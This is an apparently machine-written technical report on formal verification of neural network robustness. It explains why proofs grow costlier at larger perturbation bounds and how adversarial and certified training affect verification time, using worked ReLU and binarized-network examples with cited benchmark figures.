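# Why proving robustness costs more at larger perturbation bounds, and why adversarially trained networks can be faster to verify at the same bound

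## What does it mean to verify a network at a given perturbation bound, and what does it cost?

Neural network verification proves mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. For image classifiers, the property to be proved is usually robustness, which means that small changes to an image never change the network's label. Interest in these proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are altered images that look the same as the originals to a person but that the network misclassifies, often with high confidence. Attack programs search for these images, but a failed search does not prove that none exist.

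Proving that a network is robust takes a lot of computation, and the amount depends on how large a change to the input the proof must cover and on how the network was trained. For a single network, the proof usually takes longer as the permitted change grows. But when the permitted change is fixed, a network trained to withstand larger changes is often faster to verify. These observations are compatible because the first concerns the size of the change the proof covers, while the second concerns the size of the changes used in training.

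### The question put to a verifier

An image from MNIST, the standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The perturbation bound ε is the most that each pixel may move up or down, independently of the others. For an original image x₀, the perturbation set contains all images x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. This set is a 784-dimensional box, which mathematicians call a ball in the maximum norm. It contains infinitely many images, so nobody can check them one at a time.

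A classifier computes one score per label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin of an image is the score of the true label minus the highest score among the wrong labels. The network is robust at x₀ for the bound ε if the margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set. An image in the set with a negative margin is a counterexample. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues show one for a handwritten eight at ε = 0.1 in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. They first ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network still labelled the worst image PGD found "eight", but an exhaustive solver then found an image in the same perturbation set that the network labels "two".

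The perturbation set at one ε contains the sets at all smaller ε, so a proof of robustness at one ε also holds at every smaller one, and a counterexample remains a counterexample at every larger one. Each image therefore has a robustness radius, the smallest ε at which a counterexample exists. In *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced the solver of that name, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out that binary search over ε can find this radius to any desired precision. For one of their test points, it lay between 0.025 and 0.05.

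Verifiable accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at the chosen ε. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, stress that this figure depends on a time budget and is only a lower limit on the true share of robust inputs. Attacks provide an upper limit. On one of the MNIST networks that Gowal and colleagues trained, PGD produced errors on 2.11% of test images at ε = 0.1, and the verifier failed to prove robustness for 2.23%. The true error rate at that ε lies between these two figures, which are unusually close.

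### Neurons, intervals and branches

Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs that sum if it is positive (the neuron is active) or zero otherwise (the neuron is inactive). Both cases are linear, so if every neuron's case were known, the network would reduce to one linear function, and a standard linear programming solver could quickly find the worst margin.

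Interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation, is the fastest way to find out which cases can occur. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. If the intervals entering a layer with weights W and offsets b have centres μ and half-widths r, the new centres are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

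A toy network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, can be checked by hand. One ReLU receives x₁ + x₂, another receives x₁ − x₂, and the margin is the first ReLU's output minus the second's, minus 0.5. With no perturbation the margin is 0.3. At ε = 0.05 the sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the difference between 0.1 and 0.3, so the margin is at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, which proves the network robust at that bound. At ε = 0.1 the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which proves neither that the network is robust nor that it isn't.

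Yet the toy network is robust at 0.1. Both neurons remain active within that bound, so x₁ cancels out and the margin is exactly 2x₂ − 0.5, which never falls below 0.1. The interval calculation failed to show this because it combined the lowest possible sum with the highest possible difference, which would require x₁ to be 0.5 and 0.7 at once. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that, in general, interval arithmetic ignores the dependencies between neurons, and the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

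When ε rises to 0.12, the input to the difference neuron ranges from −0.04 to 0.44, so the neuron could be active or inactive. A ReLU is stable if the computed limits on its input stay on one side of zero, which lets the verifier replace it with a linear function. Otherwise it is unstable, and the verifier can branch and solve each case separately. If the difference neuron is active, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.06. If it is inactive, x₂ is at least as large as x₁, so both are at least 0.48 and the margin is at least 0.46. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust at 0.12 too.

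Each unstable neuron requires two cases, so n of them require up to 2ⁿ, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They tested Reluplex on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which the worst case is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. In practice, Reluplex branches only when it has to, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

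### Exact and incomplete verifiers

Given enough time, an exact verifier (also called "complete") will either prove robustness or find a counterexample for every input. Reluplex is one such verifier. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes another, which uses a commercial optimiser with one binary variable for each unstable ReLU. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers can also exactly verify binarized networks, whose activations take only two values.

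An incomplete verifier works instead with a relaxation, a simpler and larger set of neuron values that is certain to contain the real ones. If the relaxed set contains no misclassification, the proof is valid. If it does contain one, the misclassification may exist only in the relaxation, so the input stays undecided. Plain interval arithmetic is an incomplete verifier, and it leaves the toy network at ε = 0.1 undecided however long it is given.

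The two families have since largely merged. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual contest in 2026, computes fast incomplete bounds on a graphics processor and branches where those bounds are inconclusive, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Even so, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that challenging properties often remain infeasible to solve with a reasonable amount of computation.

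Katz and colleagues gave a proof in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which is a reason not to expect a verifier that is fast on every network. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but every known algorithm that can always decide whether a counterexample exists has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. The proof translates logical formulas into networks, so a fast verifier could also quickly solve a hard problem in logic. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. The result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

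The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks and does not relate difficulty to ε. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Since a stable ReLU acts as a linear function, only the unstable ones matter for a particular image. Both the perturbation bound and the training method can change how many there are, so one network can be much faster to verify than another of the same size.

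### What "cost" means

An exact verifier such as that of Tjeng and colleagues spends build time computing limits for the neurons and setting up the problem, then solve time on the search itself. Reducing build time can increase solve time by much more. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, their verifier averaged 3.44 seconds to build and 0.08 seconds to solve. When they computed the neuron limits over all valid images instead of over the perturbation set alone, build time fell to 1.49 seconds per image (after a one-off calculation of about an hour), but solve time rose to 56.47 seconds, and the average number of cases the solver explored rose from about 2 to about 650.

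Exact verifiers can run for days, so experimenters set a timeout, a fixed limit at which they stop the run. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 20 minutes of solve time, and Xiao and colleagues allowed 2 minutes in most of their experiments. The 2026 competition scores a tool on each combination of network, property and time limit, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout and no bonus for speed. Timeouts make average times harder to compare, because a run stopped at the limit would have taken longer by an unknown amount. The average for a hard set of images therefore comes out too low, and dropping the timed-out runs lowers it further.

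None of this applies to a single pass of interval arithmetic. Gowal and colleagues put its cost at about two ordinary evaluations of the network, and ε enters the formulas only as a number, so the count of operations is the same at 0.01 as at 0.4. The price of a larger bound appears in the answers instead. Gowal and colleagues report results at three bounds for what is apparently one MNIST network, since the training settings and the error on unperturbed images (1.66%) are identical in each row:

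| Verification bound ε | Not proved by interval arithmetic | Not proved by the exact solver within its time limit | Misclassified under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 3.90% |
| 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 6.12% |
| 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 10.34% |

Part of the rise occurs because more images have counterexamples at a larger ε. But the share of test images that interval arithmetic fails to prove robust and PGD fails to break also grows, from 0.63% at ε = 0.2 to 4.67% at ε = 0.4. This network is a favourable case because it was trained to make interval limits tight. On an arbitrary network, those limits can be so loose that they prove very little.

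### Two ways to train for robustness

Adversarial training trains a network on images perturbed to raise its loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) frames this as choosing the weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each image is the highest that any permitted perturbation can cause. PGD approximates that highest loss. It starts at a point in the box around the image, then repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and returns any pixel that has left the box to the edge. The network then trains on the resulting image. Because PGD may miss the worst image, the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true worst case, and the training doesn't guarantee that the finished network is robust. The network may also be hard to verify. With an hour per image, Xiao and colleagues'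 verifier proved robustness at ε = 0.1 for 19 of the first 100 images on an adversarially trained MNIST network, although the network classified 99.17% of unperturbed test images correctly.

Certified training replaces the attack with a conservative calculation. Gowal and colleagues use interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on the true label's score and an upper bound on every other label's score, then train the network to minimise the loss on these bounds, mixed with the ordinary loss. They raise ε from zero to its final value during training, because starting at the full value makes learning unstable. The loss computed from the bounds is an upper limit on the worst-case loss, so reducing it yields proofs directly. The resulting networks are less accurate on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 8/255, their certified network misclassified 50.51%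 of unperturbed test images, compared with 20.33% for an adversarially trained one. Interval arithmetic is still at the core of all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), but several of them now combine the certified loss with an adversarial one, so the two kinds of training are less distinct than they were in 2019.

### Training bound and verification bound

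Both kinds of training use a value of ε, the training bound, to set the size of the box. Verification of the finished network uses its own ε, the verification bound. The two bounds can differ, and often should. For example, Gowal and colleagues got their lowest verified error on MNIST at a verification bound of 0.1 from a network with a training bound of 0.2. Kaulen and colleagues now treat the ratio between the two bounds as a setting to tune. A phrase such as "the network for ε = 0.1" could therefore refer to either bound.

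This report examines two claims. The first is that, for a single trained network with fixed weights, an exact verifier usually needs more time to prove robustness as the verification bound rises. On one of the collision-avoidance networks, for example, Reluplex proved robustness around one input in 6 seconds at a bound of 0.01 and in 14,560 seconds at 0.1. The second claim is that, among networks of the same design checked at the same verification bound, those with a larger training bound are often faster to verify.

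Testing either claim requires varying the training bound or the verification bound while holding the other fixed, and many published comparisons do not do this. On CIFAR-10, for instance, Gowal and colleagues verified each network only at its own training bound, 2/255 or 8/255. Any difference in verification time between two such networks would mix the effect of a larger box with the effect of different weights. The two claims predict opposite effects, so the network with the larger bound could take more or less time to verify.

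## Why does a larger bound make the proof harder for a ReLU network?

Raising the perturbation bound ε widens the range of values each neuron can take. Once a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, the verifier can no longer replace that ReLU with a linear function. For neurons in the first layer, a short calculation gives the exact ε at which this happens.

### The bound at which a neuron becomes unstable

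A first-layer neuron with weights w and offset b receives the input z = w·x + b. Let c be the value of z at the original image. Moving pixel i by ε changes z by at most ε|wᵢ|, and because the pixels move independently, all these changes can push z in the same direction at once. The lowest and highest values of z are therefore l = c − r and u = c + r, where r = ε‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. These limits have opposite signs when r is larger than |c|, so the neuron is unstable exactly when

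ε > |c| / ‖w‖₁

Suppose a neuron takes input from all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and its weights average 0.02 in absolute value. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 15.7, and if c is 1, the neuron becomes unstable once ε passes 0.064. A small change to each pixel is enough because the neuron sums the weighted changes from all 784 pixels.

The formula allows every pixel to move by ε in both directions. But pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and Tjeng and colleagues build this limit into their verifier. A black pixel can only become brighter, so the true range of z may be narrower than the formula gives, and the neuron may remain stable up to a slightly larger ε.

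Each first-layer neuron becomes unstable once ε exceeds that neuron's threshold, so the number of unstable first-layer neurons never falls as ε grows. Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in all layers of three MNIST networks designed to be robust at ε = 0.1, and the count rose with ε in each. The rise was fairly gradual in two of the networks, but in the third, which came from certified training, the count jumped just above ε = 0.102. This jump suggests that training can move the thresholds.

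Solve time depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. At ε = 0.1, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues took 46 seconds per image on a network with 48,064 ReLUs, of which 312 were unstable on average, and 136 seconds on one with only 4,804 ReLUs, of which 546 were unstable. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) likewise treats the number of neurons left to branch on as an important statistic for estimating a problem's difficulty.

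The number of unstable ReLUs is still only a rough guide to verification time. A third network, with 298 unstable ReLUs, took 312 seconds per image. One difference was that the verifier couldn't rule out any wrong labels for this network before the search began, whereas it ruled out nearly seven of the nine for the 48,064-ReLU network. It rules out a label when that label's highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other label. A larger ε widens the range of every score, so it also tends to leave more labels for the solver to check.

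### From one formula to many cases

If no neuron is unstable, the network is linear over the whole perturbation set. The margin over a wrong label is then m₀ + g·(x − x₀), where m₀ is the margin at the original image x₀ and g contains the margin's slope with respect to each pixel. The margin is lowest when every pixel moves by ε in the direction that reduces it, which gives m₀ − ε‖g‖₁. Computing this minimum for each wrong label shows whether the network is robust. If a minimum is negative, the image with those pixel changes is a counterexample.

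Each time ε passes a threshold, another neuron becomes unstable, which can double the number of cases. Verifiers first use a relaxation to try to avoid examining most of these cases. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the common relaxation, which places a straight line above the ReLU from (l, 0) to (u, u). The tightest version allows any output in the triangle between this line and the ReLU.

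At input z, the line has height u(z − l)/(u − l). It is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows an output as high as

−lu / (u − l) = (r² − c²) / (2r)

The second form comes from substituting l = c − r and u = c + r. The error is zero at r = |c|, where the neuron reaches its threshold, and increases as r grows. When r is much larger than |c|, the error is close to r/2, so doubling ε roughly doubles the error.

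A larger ε adds relaxation error from newly unstable neurons and increases the error from those that were already unstable. The true lowest margin also falls as the perturbation set grows, which leaves less room for error before the relaxation fails to prove robustness and the verifier has to branch.

### A network with two neurons

A small example shows each stage. The original input is x = (0.5, 0.5), and the network computes:

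- z₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.3
- z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5
- margin = 0.93 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

At the original input, z₁ is 0.3 and z₂ is −0.5. Both neurons have ‖w‖₁ = 2, so z₁ becomes unstable above ε = 0.15 and z₂ above ε = 0.25.

| ε | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Unstable | Margin from the relaxation | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.7 to −0.3 | neither | 0.43 | 0.43 |
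| 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.7 | −0.9 to −0.1 | z₁ | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | −1.1 to 0.1 | both | −0.02 | 0.03 |

At ε = 0.1 the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so the margin is 0.63 − x₁ + x₂. Its lowest value is 0.63 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.43.

At ε = 0.2 the first neuron is unstable, but the relaxation still proves the exact margin of 0.23. The worst input, (0.7, 0.3), puts z₁ at its upper limit of 0.7. The straight line meets the ReLU there, so the relaxation adds no error at that input.

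At ε = 0.3 both neurons are unstable. At the worst input, (0.8, 0.2), z₁ is again at its upper limit, now 0.9, while z₂ is −0.5, in the middle of its range. The true output of the second ReLU is 0, but the line allows 0.05, so the relaxed margin is 0.93 − 0.9 − 0.05 = −0.02. The network is robust at this bound, but the relaxation can't prove it because the relaxed margin is negative.

Branching on z₂ finishes the proof. If the second neuron is inactive, its output is 0 and the margin is at least 0.93 − 0.9 = 0.03. If it is active, x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1.5. Neither input can exceed 0.8, so both must be at least 0.7. In this smaller region z₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so the first neuron is stable again, and the margin is at least 0.53. The lowest margin over both cases is 0.03.

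If the solver had branched on z₁ first, it would still have had to split z₂. In the case where the first neuron is active, the relaxed margin is still −0.02, because all the error at the worst input comes from the second neuron. The number of cases therefore depends on which neurons the solver picks as well as on how many are unstable.

When both neurons are unstable, the relaxed margin is 0.88 − 3ε, while the true lowest margin is 0.63 − 2ε. The relaxation alone can therefore prove robustness up to about ε = 0.293, well past both thresholds. Between 0.293 and 0.315, the network is still robust, but the solver has to branch to prove it. Above 0.315, a counterexample exists, and the solver has to find one instead.

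With the triangle relaxation, reducing ε shrinks every triangle, so any set of cases that proves robustness at one ε also proves it at every smaller ε. As ε rises towards the robustness radius, the smallest sufficient set of cases therefore stays the same size or grows. But solvers don't always find the smallest set. Their choice of splits depends on limits that change with ε, so an individual run can be faster at a slightly larger bound.

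### How the error grows from layer to layer

In a deeper network, relaxation error in one layer can make neurons in the next layer look unstable when they are not. Suppose the margin in the example were the input to another ReLU. At ε = 0.3 its true range is 0.03 to 0.93, so the new neuron is always active. But the relaxation gives a lower limit of −0.02, so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and applies a triangle relaxation to it, which adds error to the layer after it.

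The size of the effect depends on the weights between the layers. If a second-layer neuron multiplies the output of first-layer neuron j by vⱼ, the relaxation can overstate its upper limit by as much as the sum of vⱼ(−lⱼuⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ) over the unstable neurons with positive vⱼ. Unstable neurons with negative vⱼ affect the lower limit in the same way. In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.3, the formula gives a worst-case error of about 0.32 in the margin, but the actual error was 0.05.

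Modern verifiers track some of the dependence between neurons by expressing each neuron's limits as linear functions of the input. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting lower limit as A·x₀ − |A|ε plus a constant, where |A|ε means ε times the sum of the absolute values in A. This has the same form as the first-layer rule, with A in place of the neuron's own weights. The bound ε appears directly in the formula and also affects A and the constant, because both depend on the relaxations in earlier layers.

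### Where the limits enter the solver's problem

The exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues turns each unstable ReLU into a few inequalities that a mixed-integer optimiser can handle. With input z, output y and a binary variable a, they are:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- a is either 0 or 1

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z, so the encoding reproduces the ReLU exactly. But the optimiser starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation. It branches on a only if the result is inconclusive.

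The limits l and u are the coefficients in these inequalities. For z₂ at ε = 0.3, the inequalities become y ≤ 0.1a and y ≤ z₂ + 1.1(1 − a). At z₂ = −0.5, the optimiser can set a = 0.5, which allows an output of 0.05. This is the same error that made the relaxed margin negative. Wider limits would allow a larger output at the same input, even for the same perturbation set.

An ablation by Tjeng and colleagues isolates the effect of the limits l and u. They kept the network, the images and the question at ε = 0.1 the same, but computed the limits over all valid images. This raised the mean solve time from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds. The median number of nodes (each one a linear program in the search) rose from 0 to 65, so the wider limits affected typical images as well as a few hard ones. The solver also timed out on 0.47% of images, up from none, so the mean understates the time needed to solve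 every image.

The two-neuron network behaves the same way. If both inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, z₁ ranges from −0.7 to 1.3 and z₂ from −1.5 to 0.5. With those limits, the relaxation at ε = 0.1 gives a margin of −0.10, whereas it gave 0.43 with the correct limits, without branching.

In a second ablation, Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values. For z₂ at ε = 0.3, this would change the limits from −1.1 and 0.1 to −1.1 and 1.1, and increase the largest relaxation error from 0.09 to 0.55. In their experiment, mean solve time rose to 133.03 seconds and the mean number of nodes to 1,279, and the solver timed out on 3% of images.

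Neither ablation varied ε in the verification query, so they don't measure the whole effect of a larger bound. They show that wider limits are enough to make the search hundreds of times slower, and a larger ε always widens the limits of any first-layer neuron whose value can still move further up or down.

Build time can also rise with ε. The verifier begins with interval arithmetic, which is exact for the first layer. In later layers, it then solves linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still uncertain, because these programs give tighter limits but are slower. When Tjeng and colleagues skipped the interval step and went straight to linear programs, mean build time rose from 3.44 to 7.66 seconds and the number of nodes stayed the same. A larger ε leaves more neurons uncertain after the interval step, so more of them need the slower calculation. More unstable neurons can also slow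 a verifier that never branches on neurons. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks that model electrical power grids, using an incomplete method that solves two linear programs for each unstable neuron.

The ablations are at least seven years old, but tight limits still help the leading verifiers. According to Zhou and colleagues, verifiers usually compute the limits for hidden neurons once, at the start, because recomputing all of them after each split takes too long. Their method uses each split to shrink the input region and then updates the limits with little computation, much as the case z₂ ≥ 0 shrank the region in the example and made z₁ stable. On some benchmarks this reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96%. The method became part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that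 won the 2025 competition.

### Recent measurements of time against ε

Several 2026 papers test the same networks at more than one ε, although each checks something other than whether small pixel changes can alter an image's label. Proofs are usually hardest at the largest ε, but the difficulty doesn't always rise smoothly with ε.

In an earlier study of changes to brightness, contrast and colour, *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022), successful proofs took roughly constant time while the permitted change was small. Once the change or the network was large enough for the verifier to start refining its limits, time grew approximately exponentially with the size of the change. One would expect this pattern if relaxation error adds little time until it is large enough to block the proof.

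Proof time rose more abruptly in a test of global robustness. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, checked all pairs of inputs within ε of each other across a network's whole input domain. Their stricter property requires that if the network is sufficiently confident about one input in a pair, it gives the other the same label. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the proof for a 500-ReLU network that recognises human activities from sensor readings took 1.40 seconds at ε = 0.001 but was unfinished after two hours at ε = 0.01. With a threshold of 0.99, the same increase in ε raised the time only from 2.36 to 2.50 seconds.

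Athavale and colleagues explain that a larger ε lets the outputs for the two inputs differ more, so the verifier is more likely to have to split the problem. A higher confidence threshold makes the proof easier by removing many pairs from consideration. On a network with only seven ReLUs, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the verification time only from 1.34 to 1.45 seconds.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) reports figures that are harder to interpret. It uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour. The procedure starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time. It accepts a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's for every input within ε of the sample images. One of the test cases, TaxiNet,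 estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of a runway.

| Network | ε | Mean total time | Mean number of components kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (31 neurons) | 0.005 | 677 s | 14.5 |
| | 0.009 | 664 s | 15.8 |
| | 0.010 | 612 s | 15.8 |
| | 0.050 | 1,700 s | 28.8 |
| TaxiNet (8 filters) | 0.001 | 202 s | 6.1 |
| | 0.005 | 180 s | 6.8 |
| | 0.010 | 271 s | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (72 filters) | 0.007 | 2,104 s | 18.0 |
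| | 0.012 | 2,226 s | 18.9 |
| | 0.015 | 2,971 s | 19.2 |

The largest ε took the longest on all three networks, but on MNIST and TaxiNet the total time fell slightly before it rose. These early decreases are small compared with the variation between runs. Each total also covers a series of proofs, and the outcome of one determines which circuit the verifier checks next, so it doesn't check the same circuits at every ε. At ε = 0.05 on MNIST, the procedure could remove only about two of the 31 neurons, so most attempts ended without a proof. The table therefore gives little information about how long a single successful proof takes.

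*FocusBranch* (2026) uses ε for the number of pixels that may change, each to any valid value. With a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks, its verifier settled 99.8% of instances at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. The paper gives no mean times because the runs used different machines. Part of the difficulty comes from the number of possible pixel sets, which for a 784-pixel image grows from about 80 million at three pixels to about 2.4 trillion at five. This growth doesn't occur when ε instead limits how much every pixel may change.

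## How does a larger bound enlarge the problem for a SAT solver?

The verifiers described so far track ranges of real numbers. In a binarized network, every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so a verifier can use logic instead. A larger ε enlarges the problem by letting more pixels change value, while the rules for the neurons stay the same.

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents EEV, a verifier that turns each robustness question into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. In EEV, the conditions describe the perturbation set, the network and a wrong label. An assignment that meets them all is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that the network is robust at the image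 being tested.

This approach also avoids rounding errors. Most exact verifiers for real-valued networks don't model floating-point arithmetic exactly, so they can wrongly certify a network as robust, as Jia (2021) shows in *Towards Reliable AI via Efficient Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*.

### From pixels to true-or-false variables

EEV divides each pixel's brightness by a step s and rounds the result to a whole number. This rounding is part of the network, so images that round to the same numbers get the same label. A proof covers all of them, but it doesn't apply to a network with the same weights and no rounding.

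Suppose a pixel's rounded value v can range from a to b within the perturbation set. EEV represents the pixel with b − a variables and sets v = a + t₁ + … + t_(b−a), counting true as 1 and false as 0. Extra conditions make the variables become true in order, so each value has only one encoding. If a equals b, the pixel is fixed and needs no variables; otherwise, it is free.

The number of variables per pixel is roughly 2ε/s, where s is the quantization step. With s = 1/255, which reproduces ordinary 8-bit images, a pixel at 0.5 needs 51 variables at ε = 0.1 and about twice as many at ε = 0.2. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks (Supplementary Material)*, Jia and Rinard (2020) use a much coarser step for MNIST, s = 0.61, slightly more than twice the largest ε they consider. They report that the choice of step had no noticeable effect on test accuracy.

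The paper's rounding notation is inconsistent, with one formula rounding down and another rounding to the nearest whole number. If v is rounded to the nearest whole number, it changes from 0 to 1 at a brightness of 0.305 and from 1 to 2 at 0.915. When ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing these limits by 0.61 gives 0.66 and 0.98, which both round to 1, so the pixel is fixed. When ε = 0.2, it can move between 0.3 and 0.7. Dividing by 0.61 now gives 0.49 and 1.15, which round to 0 and 1, so the pixel is free.

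| Original brightness | Possible v at ε = 0.1 | at ε = 0.2 | at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 (white) | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

Rounding down would move the change from 0 to 1 to 0.61. The white pixel would then be fixed at all three bounds. The black pixel would still stay fixed, and the pixel at 0.5 would still become free between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

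A pixel becomes free when ε exceeds its distance from the nearest brightness at which v changes. At ε = 0.1, pixels with a brightness between 0.205 and 0.405 or above 0.815 are free. At ε = 0.3, almost every pixel brighter than 0.005 is free. No pixel needs more than one variable at these bounds, because the two brightnesses at which v changes are 0.61 apart and a pixel's range is at most 0.6 wide.

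Most of an MNIST image is black background, which stays fixed throughout. But in a ReLU network without rounding, every black pixel can brighten slightly, widening the range of the neurons it feeds.

### Neurons as counting rules

A binarized neuron sums its weighted inputs, rescales the sum with constants fixed after training, and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero. EEV rewrites this calculation as a count. An input x with weight 1 contributes x, and an input with weight 0 contributes nothing. An input with weight −1 contributes −x, which equals (not x) − 1, so EEV counts "not x" and moves the −1 to the other side of the inequality.

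For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 ≥ 0. Replacing −x₂ with (not x₂) − 1 gives x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃", called literals, are true. In general, a neuron outputs 1 if at least k of its n literals are true, or at most k if the rescaling constant is negative. The condition that a wrong label scores higher than the true one is also a counting rule.

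The rules for the hidden neurons don't depend on the image or on ε, so EEV can build them in one pass over the weights and reuse them for every image. But the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues has to compute new limits for the hidden neurons each time.

Ordinary SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of literals of which at least one must be true. Counting rules therefore have to be translated into clauses, which takes many extra variables. To test whether at least k literals are true, *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) uses a circuit that sorts the true literals first, then checks whether the k-th is true. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a network with only a few hundred neurons can produce millions of variables and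 clauses.

Jia and Rinard instead modified the existing solver MiniSat to work with counting rules directly. Their version, MiniSatCS, keeps a running count of the true and false literals in each rule. It averaged 0.66 seconds per image over 40 images on a large MNIST network trained without perturbations but with their two methods for speeding up verification. Unmodified MiniSat averaged 226 seconds on the translated rules, and RoundingSat, which handles weighted sums of true-or-false variables, averaged 34 seconds.

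### Propagating known values

Before it tries any cases, the solver works out what the known values imply, a process called propagation. Suppose T literals in a rule are known to be true and f are unknown. The final number of true literals must lie between T and T + f. If T is at least k, the output is 1. If T + f is less than k, the output is 0. Otherwise the output stays undecided.

T and T + f correspond to the lower and upper limits of a ReLU's input, and an undecided neuron corresponds to an unstable ReLU. Freeing a pixel raises f by one in each first-layer rule that uses it, and lowers T by one where its literal was true. The range from T to T + f can therefore only widen as ε grows. Undecided first-layer neurons become unknown literals in the next layer's rules.

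Propagation also works backwards, from a neuron's output to its inputs. If the output is 0 and k − 1 literals are already true, all the others must be false. If the output is 1 and n − k literals are already false, all the others must be true. Backward propagation is useful because the solver starts by requiring a wrong label, which can fix the values of neurons near the output.

### Branching and learning from a conflict

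Take three pixels with brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. In the table above, all three round to 1 in the original image. The first is free at ε = 0.1, the first two at ε = 0.2 and all three at ε = 0.3. Call their rounded values x₁, x₂ and x₃, and suppose they feed two neurons:

- A is 1 if at least two of x₁, x₂, x₃ are true.
- B is 1 if at least two of "not x₁", "not x₂", "not x₃" are true.

The network gives the wrong label only if A and B are both 0. In the original image A is 1 and B is 0, so the label is correct.

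At ε = 0.1, x₂ and x₃ are fixed at 1. This makes two literals in A's rule true, so A is 1 whatever the value of x₁. A wrong label requires A = 0, so the proof is complete.

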